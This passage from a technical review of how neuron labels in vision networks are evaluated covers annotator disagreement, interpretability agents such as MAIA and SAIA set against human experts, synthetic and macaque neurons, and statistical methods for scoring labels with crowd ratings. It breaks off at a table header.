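Annotators also choose different levels of detail. They captioned one DINO neuron "a peacock" and "peacock tail feathers", and one BigGAN neuron "faces of people" and "bottom of human faces". Such differences can greatly affect predictions of a neuron's behaviour. One annotator described an AlexNet neuron as "whiskers of animals and flowers", and another described it as "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". Only the second caption implies that the neuron would fire on the spokes of a bicycle wheel.

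Even careful annotators who use the same words can disagree about polysemantic neurons. If a neuron fires on two unrelated things and each annotator names one at random, two annotators will name the same thing half the time, or a quarter of the time if there are four things. Each caption is correct but incomplete, so more careful annotators wouldn't help. Asking them to list each meaning separately might. Bai and colleagues tested a comparable change to their software, which can return several labels for a neuron and drops any that are too similar to a better one. For one neuron in ResNet-50, it returned separate labels for polka dots and metal textures.

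Some neurons seem to have no simple meaning. Oikarinen and Weng describe one in the first layer of ResNet-152 for which neither the human annotators nor MILAN produced a clear concept. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "music" because it always picks the best match in its word list, even when that match is bad. Low agreement is the right result for such a neuron, and a high score would be a reason to doubt the method.

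These causes are hard to tell apart. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) reports the same problem among volunteers who outlined objects in murky photographs. Their instructions left out descriptions of specific objects to avoid biasing them, and this probably caused some of the disagreement. The study concludes that the sources of error are hard to separate unless annotators explain their answers. For neurons, even a short note such as "only some of the pictures fit" would distinguish a polysemantic neuron from a careless caption.

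### Mistakes that people and software share

Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. CLIP-Dissect and the annotators both misread Oikarinen and Weng's "underwater" neuron, which probably detects blue. The neuron is in the first layer of ResNet-152, where a filter covers only 7 by 7 pixels, which is hardly enough to recognise an underwater scene but easily enough to respond to the colour.

People and software both make this mistake because they base their answer on the top-activating images, and the largest areas of strong blue in photographs are often water. The images fit "blue" and "underwater" equally well, but "underwater" is the more striking description. CLIP-Dissect made a similar mistake when it gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes.

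MILAN can repeat such mistakes because it learns from human captions. In an early layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect labelled several neurons "snorkeling". MILAN described two of them as fluorescent blue and green objects and another as "underwater". The labels "snorkeling" and "underwater" could both reflect the same coincidence in the pictures, so their similarity doesn't necessarily confirm either one.

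Shared mistakes also undermine the noise ceiling, which assumes different people's errors are unrelated. Suppose the right answer accounts for 10 percent of the variance in people's ratings, a shared mistake for 11 percent, and individual errors for the remaining 79 percent. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21, as before. A label that reproduces both the right answer and the shared mistake reaches the ceiling of 0.46, while a correct label reaches only √0.10 ≈ 0.32. Adding annotators would widen this gap, because their individual errors would average out but the shared mistake would remain.

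Checking for shared mistakes therefore requires other evidence, such as new pictures that distinguish between the two explanations. If the neuron fires on a blue wall but not on a brown, muddy river, the label "underwater" is wrong, however many people wrote it.

### What disagreement can reveal about a neuron

A growing body of research on human label variation treats disagreement as potentially meaningful, whereas so far it has counted as a defect of the captions. According to *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), researchers traditionally assumed a single true label and treated disagreement as noise, but Aroyo and Welty argued that it can be informative and proposed Crowd Truth, which represents a label as a distribution over interpretations. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that variation can be genuine because people disagree, the task is subjective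 or several answers are plausible.

Neurons in MILANNOTATIONS often have several plausible descriptions. On this view, the three captions for the snake neuron describe it better together than any one does alone, and their differences suggest that a short label may mislead. A label that every annotator would write deserves more trust than one that only one in three would write, unless the annotators share a mistake. Researchers lose this information when they discard disputed neurons or keep only the majority answer.

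Not all variation between annotators is meaningful. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not label it signal or noise in advance. This seems right for neuron captions, where a careless answer can look the same as one that captures a second meaning.

In a test of multimodal models, *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) separates the items on which annotators agree from those on which they don't, and uses measures that preserve the spread of answers. Splitting MILANNOTATIONS in the same way would make it more informative. A low score on a neuron is good evidence of a problem with the method if the neuron's three captions match, but little evidence if they are unrelated. Bai and colleagues took a step in this direction by filtering neurons, but a neuron needed only one pair of loosely similar captions to pass.

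The argument carries over only so far. Much of this research concerns subjective judgements, such as whether a post is hateful, where the answer may depend on who is reading. The images that activate a neuron are the same whoever looks at them. Annotators may disagree about a simple neuron just because its 15 pictures fit more than one description. For a neuron in DINO, one annotator wrote "metal hooks" and another "rusty objects". Both can be fair summaries of pictures of rusty hooks, but the captions imply different responses to a shiny new hook and a rusty tin can. Running pictures of each through the network would show which caption is closer.

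## 2024 to 2026: interpretability agents compared with human experts

An agentic method can choose between two captions for a neuron by making images that fit only one of them and measuring the neuron's response. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built MAIA to do this and compared its labels with those of researchers who had the same tools (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024).

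### How MAIA investigates a neuron

MAIA's language model, GPT-4V in the 2024 study, writes Python programs that call a small library of functions. It often begins by fetching the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, with everything outside the active region darkened. It then lists several hypotheses based on these images. It is prompted to include both general and specific hypotheses, and combinations in case the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

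MAIA then tests the hypotheses on generated and edited pictures, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. It can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe pictures without access to the earlier hypotheses, so that they can't bias the description. When no hypothesis is left to test, MAIA writes a description and a short label.

MAIA's prompt tells it to revise its hypotheses only when a new image activates the neuron more strongly than before. This works against careful testing, because images that don't activate the neuron are also useful evidence, and it biases the label towards whatever activates the neuron most. The rule may have contributed to a failure that Rott Shaham and colleagues describe, in which MAIA generated a single underwater image that activated the neuron more strongly than any of the photographs, stopped experimenting and wrote a label that was far too specific.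 The image-editing model also had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and MAIA sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

### Eight researchers, 75 neurons

The comparison covered 100 neurons in each of three networks: ResNet-152, DINO and the image encoder of a CLIP model. Eight interpretability researchers labelled 25 of the neurons in each network, with one label per neuron. They received MAIA's prompt, wrote programs with its functions and answered in its format. The median neuron took seven rounds of experiments, and the hardest took 39.

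Rott Shaham and colleagues scored each label by how well it predicted which pictures would activate the neuron. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. Each neuron had three labels, from MAIA, MILAN and an expert, which gave a pool of 42 prompts. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts in the pool that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures from the prompts and measured how strongly each picture activated the neuron.

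The table gives the average activation on pictures that fit the label, followed by the average on pictures that don't. A good label has a high first number and a low second one.

| Network | Experts | MAIA | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.15 / 1.34 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 3.37 / 1.14 | 2.99 / 1.42 |
| CLIP | 3.29 / 1.89 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| DINO, as published | 1.97 / −0.23 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 1.03 / −0.32 |
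| DINO, recalculated from its layers | 2.75 / −0.55 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 0.46 / −0.20 | 1.03 / −0.32 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA outperforms MILAN on all three networks and is often on par with the experts. Their results support the conclusion about MILAN, but the one about the experts relies on DINO. The published averages for DINO, 1.93 and 1.97, are almost equal, but they don't match the results for the separate layers. Weighting each layer by its number of neurons reproduces MAIA's averages for the other two networks exactly and the experts' averages to within 0.12. For DINO, the same calculation gives the experts an average of 2.75. Much of the experts' lead over MAIA on DINO comes from one layer in which they labelled only about six neurons, but they remain ahead without it.

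The experts did better on two networks and slightly worse on the third. The ranking also depends on the averaging method, because neurons with a wide range of activations dominate a plain mean. When Rott Shaham and colleagues divided each activation by the neuron's 95th percentile, the experts' lead on ResNet-152 grew, to 2.34 against 1.63. On CLIP, the experts scored 1.40, below both MAIA (1.90) and MILAN (1.53).

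CLIP-Dissect runs no experiments and labels a whole network in minutes, yet its labels separate fitting from non-fitting pictures slightly better than MAIA's do on ResNet-152 (by 2.23 against 2.17) and CLIP (by 1.81 against 1.66). MAIA is far ahead only on DINO. A trial with some of MAIA's tools removed also suggests that experiments help more on some networks than on others. On the 25 ResNet-152 neurons that the experts had labelled, MAIA scored 3.53 on fitting pictures when it could use only the top-activating images and 3.56 when it could use only generated ones. On CLIP, the same change raised the score from 2.34 to 3.62. When DALL-E 3, a better image generator, replaced the original one, MAIA scored 4.64 on ResNet-152 and 4.34 on CLIP, so its tools were probably limiting its performance.

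The predictive test can detect a label that is too broad but may miss one that is too narrow. For the invented neuron that fires on all dogs and nothing else, GPT-4 might write prompts for a horse, a parrot and a frog to fit the label "animal", and none of these images would activate the neuron. For "poodle", it would write seven prompts for poodles, all of which would activate the neuron, and the non-fitting prompts might be for buses and flowers. "Poodle" would then score as well as "dog". The test can rank labels, but it can't show that the best one is complete, because every prompt comes from one of the three labels and a concept they all missed may never appear in the pool.

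### People use the labels to find the right photographs

A second experiment used ImageNet photographs instead of generated pictures. Participants on Mechanical Turk read a label and chose the matching set from four sets of four photographs. One set strongly activated the neuron and the other three were random, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Ten people answered for each of the 75 neurons that the experts had labelled.

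| Network | MILAN's label | MAIA's label | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

The expert labels ranked first on every network in this test. The published 95 percent intervals are about 4 to 6 percentage points either way, so the difference on CLIP could be due to chance, but the 14-point difference on DINO almost certainly isn't. This test is better evidence than the predictive test because the photographs are real and all three methods label the same neurons. It also measures whether a reader can tell from the label what will activate the neuron, which is one purpose of a label. But because the wrong sets are random, "animal" would be nearly as useful as "dog" for picking out four photographs of dogs.

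Together, the two experiments place MAIA well above MILAN and somewhat below the experts. "On par" is generous.

### Neurons with a known function

Both experiments compare labels with one another, so neither measures how accurate the labels are. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that accuracy is difficult to measure without knowing the true explanation. They therefore built 85 synthetic neurons using a procedure from FIND, their earlier benchmark of artificial functions for testing interpretability methods.

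A synthetic neuron is a program that imitates a neuron. It passes the picture to Grounding DINO, a detector that finds the object named in a text prompt and draws a box around it. A second model, SAM, outlines the object in the box. The program then returns a masked picture, like those produced for real neurons, and uses the detector's confidence as the activation. The prompt determines what the program detects, so if the prompt is "tail", the correct label is also "tail".

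About half of the synthetic neurons detect a single concept, such as stripes or snakes. Others imitate polysemantic neurons and respond to either of two things, such as trucks or trains. The rest are conditional. One responds to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash. This condition is hard to discover from top-activating images alone, because they fit "dog", "leash" and "dog on a leash" equally well.

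MAIA and MILAN labelled these neurons as if they were real, and the experts labelled a quarter of them. For each pair of candidate labels, ten Mechanical Turk workers then chose the one that better matched the true label. If the true label was "tail", the candidates might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

| Comparison | First label preferred |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
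| MAIA against experts | 53% |
| Experts against MILAN | 83% |

The 53 percent result is more likely a tie than the slight preference for MAIA that Rott Shaham and colleagues report. A quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, so ten judges give roughly 210 answers, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The published margin is 0.1 points, which is about what one gets by reporting the variance instead of the interval. Judges also preferred the experts to MILAN more often than they preferred MAIA to MILAN, which suggests a small advantage for the experts, though the two comparisons apparently cover different sets of neurons.

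The main weakness of human reference captions is that they can share a mistake, such as "underwater" for a neuron that detects blue. Known functions remove this weakness because the correct label is certain when a program's prompt is "blue". People still judge the labels, but they only compare two short texts with a third, which is much easier than working out what 15 pictures have in common.

Synthetic neurons are not a realistic sample of neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues took the concepts from MILANNOTATIONS and kept only those that the detector could find reliably, so every synthetic neuron has a correct label of one or two common words. Real neurons also detect edges, or the spokes-and-hub pattern that flowers share with bicycle wheels. The detector can't imitate these, and it can't easily imitate the weak, scattered responses of a polysemantic neuron. A labeling method that fails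 on synthetic neurons will probably fail on real ones, but success is less informative because synthetic neurons leave out most of what makes real ones hard to describe.

### When experts are no longer the standard

Most of the earlier studies used people's answers as the standard, but MAIA's evaluation tested human experts alongside the software. The predictive test compared labels with the neuron's responses, and the synthetic test compared them with the prompt given to the program that simulated the neuron, so the software could score higher than the experts.

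Beating an expert under these conditions is still a limited achievement. Each neuron had only one expert label, so the study can't measure how much the eight researchers would have disagreed. They used an image generator that often ignored instructions and spent a median of seven rounds on each neuron. Nobody knows how good their labels would have been after a week. A score that matches theirs means that MAIA can replace an expert who works quickly with poor tools, which would save a lot of labour, but it doesn't establish how accurate either is.

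Work on language models shows problems with using experts as the standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six problems that human researchers had already solved and published. Each concerned a circuit, a group of components that together perform a task, such as finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones.

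Some mismatches turned out to be the experts' errors. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, that token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. Some matches were also suspect, because Claude could recite the published account of the best-known circuit, including the component numbers, without running any experiment. The agent must also have used the experimental results for that circuit, because its accuracy dropped sharply once the random noise that Haklay and colleagues mixed into them exceeded 70 percent.

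The agent did about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed batch of results and answered in a single step. Haklay and colleagues point out that scoring only the final answer gives an agent no credit for testing its hypotheses. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but a user who wants correct labels has little reason to run experiments that don't improve them.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of components without an expert. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable components together. The experts' groupings scored better than the agent's average on all five tasks tested, although the agent's best run scored better than the experts on three.

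Usefulness is another standard that doesn't depend on human labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each shown mostly against its own kind of background, then tested it with the backgrounds switched. The classifier got 73.1 percent right. MAIA examined 50 of its neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background, and a classifier using only those neurons got 83.7 percent. A statistical method that used the same data to choose 22 neurons reached 75.7 percent. That method reached 86.5 percent when it was given pictures in which breed and background were unrelated, which MAIA never had. MAIA's judgements about these neurons must have been largely right, whether or not an expert would have worded them the same way.

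### Later agents replace the human judges

MAIA's successor, SAIA, checks its own conclusions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* applies it to whole classifiers and object detectors to find which visual details their answers depend on. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for some pictures that should score high and others that should score low. If the two groups' actual scores don't differ clearly, SAIA receives the results and runs another round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

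The benchmark extends the idea of synthetic neurons to 130 artificial detectors with a built-in dependency, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from the beach. The main comparison uses GPT-4 instead of crowd workers and includes no experts. GPT-4 was given the true dependency and two descriptions, and for strong dependencies it preferred SAIA's description to those of three alternatives in 59 to 62 percent of cases. One alternative was a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. Another ran ten MAIA-style agents and kept the most predictive answer, so repeated attempts alone don't explain SAIA's modest lead.

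Ten further detectors depended on two attributes. Five required both together, for example wood and a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of these, while the MAIA-style agent did so in none. The other five responded to either attribute alone. SAIA identified both in one of these and the MAIA-style agent again in none, probably because the search ends when one explanation works. A polysemantic neuron likewise responds to either of two features, so agents may well overlook the second, as many annotators do.

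SAIA also predicted scores less accurately when a detector's dependency ran counter to stereotype, such as responding more strongly to aprons worn by men. The paper attributes this to the language model's prior assumptions, which narrow the hypotheses it tries. Human experts could have the same weakness, but the study doesn't compare them with SAIA on this.

Agents have become easier to run. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues tried an openly available model, LLaVA-Next, as MAIA's backbone, but the code it wrote often failed to run. Gemini 1.0 Pro once output an activation value for a cat picture it had never generated. In 2026, *AnyBottle* uses a shortened MAIA prompt for models that run on a researcher's own machine, with instructions to use one to three prompts or edits per experiment.

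Comparisons with humans have lagged behind the development of interpretability agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tests each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 closely matched texts that shouldn't. It scores the results on seven automatic measures, without human evaluation. In vision, Chiaburu and colleagues compared software with people on two features, "branches" and "water". Their pipeline, which works from image captions and runs no experiments, explained the features and predicted activations better than the participants did. Two features are too few to generalise from, and the participants had none of the tools that MAIA's experts used.

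### Labels for neurons in a monkey's brain

The same approach now extends to biological neurons, which have no known correct labels. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) labelled 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. Researchers can't show a monkey a million pictures, so the study used digital twins, which are networks trained on recordings from the animals to predict how each neuron would respond to any image.

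Each neuron's twin processed 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Gemini 3.0 Pro described the 15 that excited the neuron most, then briefly summarized what the descriptions had in common. For neurons that are active even at rest, it did the same with the 15 images that suppressed them most. Lad and colleagues prompted it to use visual terms instead of categories, so "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" was a better answer than "an eye". This should prevent some mistakes of the "underwater" kind. The system writes each summary in a single pass, without revision, so it isn't yet an agent, though they see it as a step towards one.

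To test an account, an image generator drew new pictures from it, and a program rotated, shifted and resized them to suit the neuron. The twin then predicted the neuron's response. Random photographs adjusted in the same way served as the control.

| Area and direction | Threshold, relative to natural images | Pictures from the label | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | above 95th percentile | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
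| V1, exciting | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Lad and colleagues tested the labels against a model's predictions, without showing the generated pictures to animals or having neuroscientists write competing labels. They kept only neurons whose twins predicted real responses reasonably well, 84 percent of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52 percent in V4. The closest thing to a human comparison is that the V1 labels mention oriented edges, fine or coarse patterns and contrast, as expected from decades of experiments on that area.

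The difference from random pictures is large enough to show that the labels contain information about the twins. But a neuron counts as a success if at least one of its pictures passes the threshold, so the label "animal" would pass for a neuron that responds only to dogs if one of the generated animals was a dog. The captioner, the image generator and the V4 twin also learned from data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, so they may share blind spots. Lad and colleagues call recordings from live animals the essential next step.

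MAIA's predictive test and the monkey study both focus on pictures that make a neuron respond very strongly or hardly at all, so neither measures how well a label predicts the responses in between. When Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers judge pictures from the whole range of responses, MAIA did worse than a method that runs no experiments.

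## 2025 to 2026: measuring labels over the whole range of activations

Raters who approve a label have seen only the images that activate the neuron most. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues identify what this approval leaves out. They treat a label as a prediction that the neuron will fire on images that show the named thing and not on others. The prediction is wrong when the neuron fires on images without the thing or stays inactive on images that show it.

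Each mistake lowers a different score. If *A* is the set of images that strongly activate the neuron and *C* is the set that show the named thing, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}$$

A rater who finds that a label fits 12 of the 15 top images has measured a recall of 80 percent. The rater has not measured precision, because *C* also includes images outside the top 15, which the rater never saw. This is why the label "animal" gets a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on dogs.

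Zhou and colleagues called this same share of fitting images "precision" in 2014, because they treated the neuron as a detector and the person's judgment as the truth. Precision and recall are therefore swapped relative to the newer usage. Their lamp neuron, with 50 fitting images out of 60, has a recall of 83 percent in the newer terms.

Most rating studies asked about a group of images at once, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Oikarinen and colleagues regard this as a less precise way of asking whether the label fits each image, and classify these studies as approximately measuring recall. Recall became popular partly because it takes little work, since nobody has to check the images outside the top group.

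They also distrust caption similarity, because it assumes that every neuron has one correct description and that annotators can find it.

### Two sanity checks for a score

To find a better score, Oikarinen and colleagues put the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into a common form. In each evaluation, a formula computes a score from a list of activations and a list showing which inputs contain the thing the label names. They tested 18 formulas with two sanity checks.

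The missing labels test simulates a label that is too narrow. It takes the correct list for a neuron and changes a random half of the "present" entries to "absent". The extra labels test simulates a label that is too broad. It changes random "absent" entries to "present" until there are about twice as many "present" entries as before. In both cases the new list is clearly worse, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

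They ran the tests on neurons and other units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A formula passed if, in every test, its score fell for more than 90 percent of the units. The table gives the results for real units. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units with a known correct label. A value of 1 in that column means every correct label outscored every wrong one.

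| Formula | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Result | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson) | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass | 0.84 |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass | 0.81 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | inconclusive | 0.69 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | inconclusive | 0.80 |
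| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail | 0.66 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail | 0.80 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fail | 0.81 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail | 0.70 |
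| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail | 0.72 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail | 0.09 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | fail | 0.34 |

F1 combines the precision and recall defined above, and AUPRC summarises how precision changes as recall rises. The "inverse" versions treat the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction. WPMI is related to the formula MILAN uses to rank captions, and its result depends on the settings.

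Most failures happen because concepts are rare. If a neuron fires on 50 of 50,000 images and the correct label matches it exactly, a broader label that also covers 50 wrong images is a much worse description. But it is still correct on 49,950 images, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, and AUC falls to 0.9995. Correlation drops to 0.71 and IoU to 0.5, because the thousands of images where the neuron doesn't fire and the label doesn't apply add little to either score.

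These results weaken some earlier evidence. Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN using the inverse version of AUC, which often fails to detect labels that are too narrow. The mean activation difference, which compares the average activation on images with and without the named thing, often has the same problem. MAIA's predictive test is closely related to this measure.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace this bias to the use of generated pictures. When an evaluator generates pictures of poodles and compares them with a set of photographs, all the photographs count as poodle-free, even those that show poodles. The list of images marked as containing the concept is therefore incomplete, so evaluators tend to choose formulas that are insensitive to missing entries.

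A cheap compromise is to show raters some top-activating images and some random ones. With 25 images from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones, correlation no longer passes the extra labels test. If a label wrongly covers one image in 1,000, the 25 random images would include a wrongly covered one only about 2.5 percent of the time. Researchers therefore need a larger sample or a better way to choose it.

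Passing both tests doesn't prove that a formula is good. Cosine similarity passes, but it can change a lot if you add a constant to all of a neuron's activations, while correlation stays the same. The tests add and remove entries at random, whereas a real broad label covers related things. But Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results.

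Recall still scores 0.67 on known units, far above the near-0 value for guessing, so approval ratings can expose labels that are simply wrong, but they are a poor way to choose between related labels such as "dog" and "animal".

### Do weak activations matter?

Some researchers doubt that a label has to account for weak activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared online in 2024, examines sparse autoencoder features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus scored how well roughly 1,000 activating texts per feature matched the feature's proposed interpretation. Texts that strongly activated a feature matched its interpretation well, and the match worsened as activation weakened. According to the paper, very weak activations are not especially meaningful, so poor matches there are not a major concern.

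If the same is true of vision neurons, a good label shouldn't lose many points for images that activate the neuron slightly for no clear reason. Correlation partly allows for this, since activations close to the average contribute little to the score. But this doesn't justify labels that are too broad. If a dog neuron has zero activation on 1,900 pictures of other animals, those pictures produce no weak activations that could be dismissed as noise.

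Correlation depends on the image set. Oikarinen and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which units that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. Correlation also measures only what activates a neuron. The neuron's effect on the network's output, which they consider equally important, may need a different description.

### Fifteen images at a time

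*Beyond Top Activations* used correlation in a human study of neurons from ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Workers marked which of 15 ImageNet photographs showed the thing named in the label, and the photographs were not limited to those that activated the neuron most strongly.

The score is the activation correlation, which becomes simpler once both lists are standardised:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i,\qquad \bar a_i=\frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a},\qquad \bar c_i=\frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

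Each image contributes the product of its standardised activation and its standardised concept presence.

Measuring activations costs almost nothing because the researchers only have to run the network, but judging whether a concept is present in each image is expensive. At $0.004 per judgement, three judgements on each of 50,000 images would cost $600 per label, or $600,000 for the 1,000 labels the researchers wanted to score.

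The human study scored labels on the ImageNet validation set, which several of the methods had also used to choose their labels. This conflicts with the group's own advice, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, to score labels on data not used to write them. Short labels leave limited room for overfitting, so this overlap probably has little effect, though it may favour methods that search a long word list for the best match.

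### How rater errors swamp a rare concept

Even with unlimited money, marking every image would not give an accurate score, because Mechanical Turk workers gave the wrong answer about 23 percent of the time in a validation test with known answers. This error rate makes scores for rare concepts especially unreliable.

Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard and one worker judges them all. The worker correctly marks 77 percent of the lizard images, or about 38, but also wrongly marks 23 percent of the other 49,950 images, or about 11,500. Only about one in 300 of the marked images shows a lizard.

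Lizards appear in 0.001 of the images, the worker marks 0.2305 of the images, and 0.00077 of the images both contain a lizard and are marked. If the marks were unrelated to the truth, that overlap would be 0.001 × 0.2305 ≈ 0.00023, so the excess is 0.00054. The standard deviations are 0.0316 for the truth and 0.421 for the marks, and dividing the excess by their product gives a correlation of about 0.04 between the marks and the truth. A neuron that detects lizards perfectly would therefore score about 0.04 for the label "lizard".

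If three workers' errors are independent, taking a majority vote raises the correlation with the truth only to 0.07. The majority is still wrong 13 percent of the time, which leaves about 6,700 false marks.

The 23 percent figure is rough. The validation test covered ten ResNet-50 neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine workers per image, and used ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. Some of those labels are wrong or ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable. The researchers tried to choose clear categories but acknowledge that ambiguity remained.

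### Choosing which images to show

The researchers' first remedy, model-guided importance sampling, reduces the number of images that people have to judge by including more of the images that affect the correlation. A random sample of 180 images would contain no lizards 84 percent of the time, making it impossible to calculate a correlation.

The formula for correlation shows which images those are. With 50 lizards in 50,000 images, the standardised concept presence is about 31.6 for an image with a lizard and −0.03 for an image without one. At the same activation, a lizard image therefore contributes about 1,000 times as much to the score. Statistical theory gives the best sampling rule, which is to choose each image with a probability proportional to the size of its contribution:

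$$q^*(x_i)\propto|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

This rule requires knowing which images show lizards, which is what the raters are supposed to find out. The researchers therefore let SigLIP make a first guess. The procedure has four steps:

1. The network computes the neuron's activation on all 50,000 images, and SigLIP estimates how likely each image is to show the named thing.
2. A program multiplies the two standardised values for each image. The larger the product, in either direction, the higher the image's chance of selection.
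3. The program makes 80 percent of the selection follow these chances and 20 percent purely random, so every image has some chance of selection.
4. Raters judge the selected images, and the program weights each image by *p/q*, its chance under random sampling divided by its actual chance.

The weights in the last step are necessary because the sample contains far too many lizards. Suppose SigLIP recognises lizards well and half of the 180 draws land on the 50 lizard images. Each of those images is then 500 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample, so its weight is 1/500. Together, the 90 lizard draws count as 0.18 images, the average number of lizards in a random sample of 180. The other 90 draws each have a weight of about 2 and together count as about 180 images. The weighted score reflects the true proportions but uses 90 observations of how the neuron responds to lizards, instead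 of none or one.

SigLIP's predictions determine which images people see, but not how people judge them. If SigLIP fails to recognise a concept, the score becomes less precise but not systematically too high or too low. Making 20 percent of the selections at random also limits the loss of precision, because no image can get a weight above 5.

The researchers simulated samples of 180 images for all 2,048 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, and grouped the neurons by how well SigLIP detected the concept in the label. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The errors are average differences from the true correlation, as a percentage of that correlation.

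| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, random sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling cut the error by a factor of seven for the half of the neurons where SigLIP was nearly perfect, but made almost no difference where SigLIP was close to guessing. However, these labels came from ImageNet's categories, which SigLIP probably recognises more easily than a label such as "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

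The choice of image-text model matters little. Replacing SigLIP with the older CLIP made the error about 5 percent larger. Sampling by activation alone, with no image-text model, was less efficient but still much better than random sampling. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that guided sampling needs about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

Weighting can't fix rater error. In the lizard example, workers wrongly mark about 21 of the 90 images without a lizard. With a weight of 2, these count as about 41 images, while the correctly marked lizards count as 0.14 of an image. The weighted answers still imply that 23 percent of all images show lizards, the same share as when one worker judged the whole set.

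### Weighing the votes

The second remedy, Bayesian rating aggregation, treats each vote as evidence of whether a concept is present. When the concept is rare, a "yes" is more likely to be a mistake than a "no", so two "yes" votes out of three should not be enough to conclude that it is present.

Let β be the probability, before anyone votes, that an image shows the named thing, and let η be the rate at which raters err. If *y* of *m* raters say yes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the thing is present:

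$$c=\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}+(1-\beta)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

The researchers set β to 0.05, so the odds start at 1 to 19. A correct yes is 0.77 / 0.23 ≈ 3.35 times as likely as a false one, so each yes multiplies the odds by 3.35 and each no divides them by the same number. Three yes votes raise the odds to 37.5 to 19, a probability of 0.66. With two yes votes and one no, the no cancels one yes, leaving odds of 3.35 to 19, a probability of 0.15.

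| Yes votes out of three | Average | Majority vote | Bayesian, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
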